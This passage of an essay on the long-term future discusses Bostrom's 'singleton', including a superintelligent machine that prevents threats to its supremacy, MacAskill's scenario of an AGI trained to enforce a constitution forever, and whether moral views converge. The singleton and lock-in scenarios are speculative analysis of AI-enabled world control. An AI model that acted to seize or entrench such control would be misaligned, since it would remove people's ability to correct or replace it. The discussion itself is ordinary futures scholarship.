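Competition can end when one competitor wins. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) describes a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its territory, such as taxes. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few basic rules and otherwise left people alone. It could contain an enormous variety of people pursuing their own aims.

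A singleton could prevent everything that Bostrom, Hanson and Alexander fear. It could stop colonists from racing and change the rules so that minds that play do as well as minds that only work. But if it went bad, the whole civilisation would too. Today a badly run country loses people and influence to its neighbours, and its citizens can see that others live better, but a singleton would have no neighbours. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, and thinks it might then last forever.

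Values could also become permanent without a single ruler. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* summarises a paper by the philosopher William MacAskill on how this could happen. The people in charge could write a constitution and train an AGI to understand and enforce it. They could store copies of that AGI in many places and occasionally reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. They could also ask the original what the constitution was meant to say.

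Other changes could have a similar effect. Values have always changed partly because people die and their children disagree with them. Digital minds needn't die, and their makers could choose what the next generation wants. People might also alter their own minds to make their views permanent. MacAskill thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years, and he expects many of these technologies to follow quickly if it does.

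A reader of Forethought asked whether natural selection would continue among several immortal powers with conflicting values. It would if they could take resources from each other. But MacAskill replied that a star system may be so much easier to defend than to attack that whoever holds it first can keep it. If so, the early division of space would last, apart from trades and gifts, and the powers could keep their conflicting values forever.

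Lock-in considerably weakens the case that final values would converge. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody locks in a set of values. Competition then has about a 61% chance of lasting 50 years but less than a 1% chance of lasting 500. If good values slowed growth by two percentage points a year, lock-in would probably come before competition had destroyed them. If they slowed it by twenty, competition might well destroy them first, and lock-in would then preserve the values that competition had already changed.

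Who wins also depends on chance and early decisions. The winners in two histories could use the same machines for different ends, like the two automated states imagined earlier, and a stable lock-in would preserve that difference while it lasted. The more decisive the advantage AI gives, the sooner one side could win and the more its values would matter. Determinists stress this same advantage when they argue that everyone must adopt AI.

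### Whether moral agreement could do it instead

Different winners could still end up with the same final values if all of them thought carefully and reached the same conclusions. Competition would not need to weed out other values for this to happen. Bostrom mentions this possibility, and he counts as a singleton any civilisation in which everyone has come to share the same basic goals.

Assadi gives three reasons why people's values might converge. First, people who seem to disagree about values may really disagree about facts. A socialist and a conservative may both want the poor to be better off and differ only about which policies would help, in which case better social science could lead them to agree. Second, there may be objective moral truths that careful inquirers eventually discover, as they discover the laws of physics. Third, even if there are no such truths, people might reach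 the same values if they all reflected independently in the right way.

The first reason surely applies to some disputes, but it can't settle all of them. Two people could agree on every fact about how animals live on farms and still disagree about how much their suffering matters. The second works only if moral truths exist, people can discover them, and people then care about them. A dictator could become convinced that he ought to share his power and keep it anyway. The third works only if there is one right way to reflect. If there are several, or if people with different starting points reach different conclusions, they could disagree as much after reflection as before.

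The evidence so far on whether moral views converge is mixed. Slavery was legal in most of the world in 1750 and is legal almost nowhere today, which looks like moral progress toward a shared view. But Britain also used its navy and diplomats to press other countries into giving up the slave trade, so argument alone doesn't explain the change. Philosophers have had more time than most people to reflect, but their agreement is limited. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 62% accepted or leaned toward the view that there are objective moral truths, but respondents divided fairly evenly among the three main theories of what makes an action right.

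Moral agreement may need only more time and better minds, and advanced AI might supply both. But a government that locks in its values as soon as it wins will never find out whether further thought would have changed them. Convergence through moral reflection therefore depends on whether the winners choose to reflect and let others argue with them.
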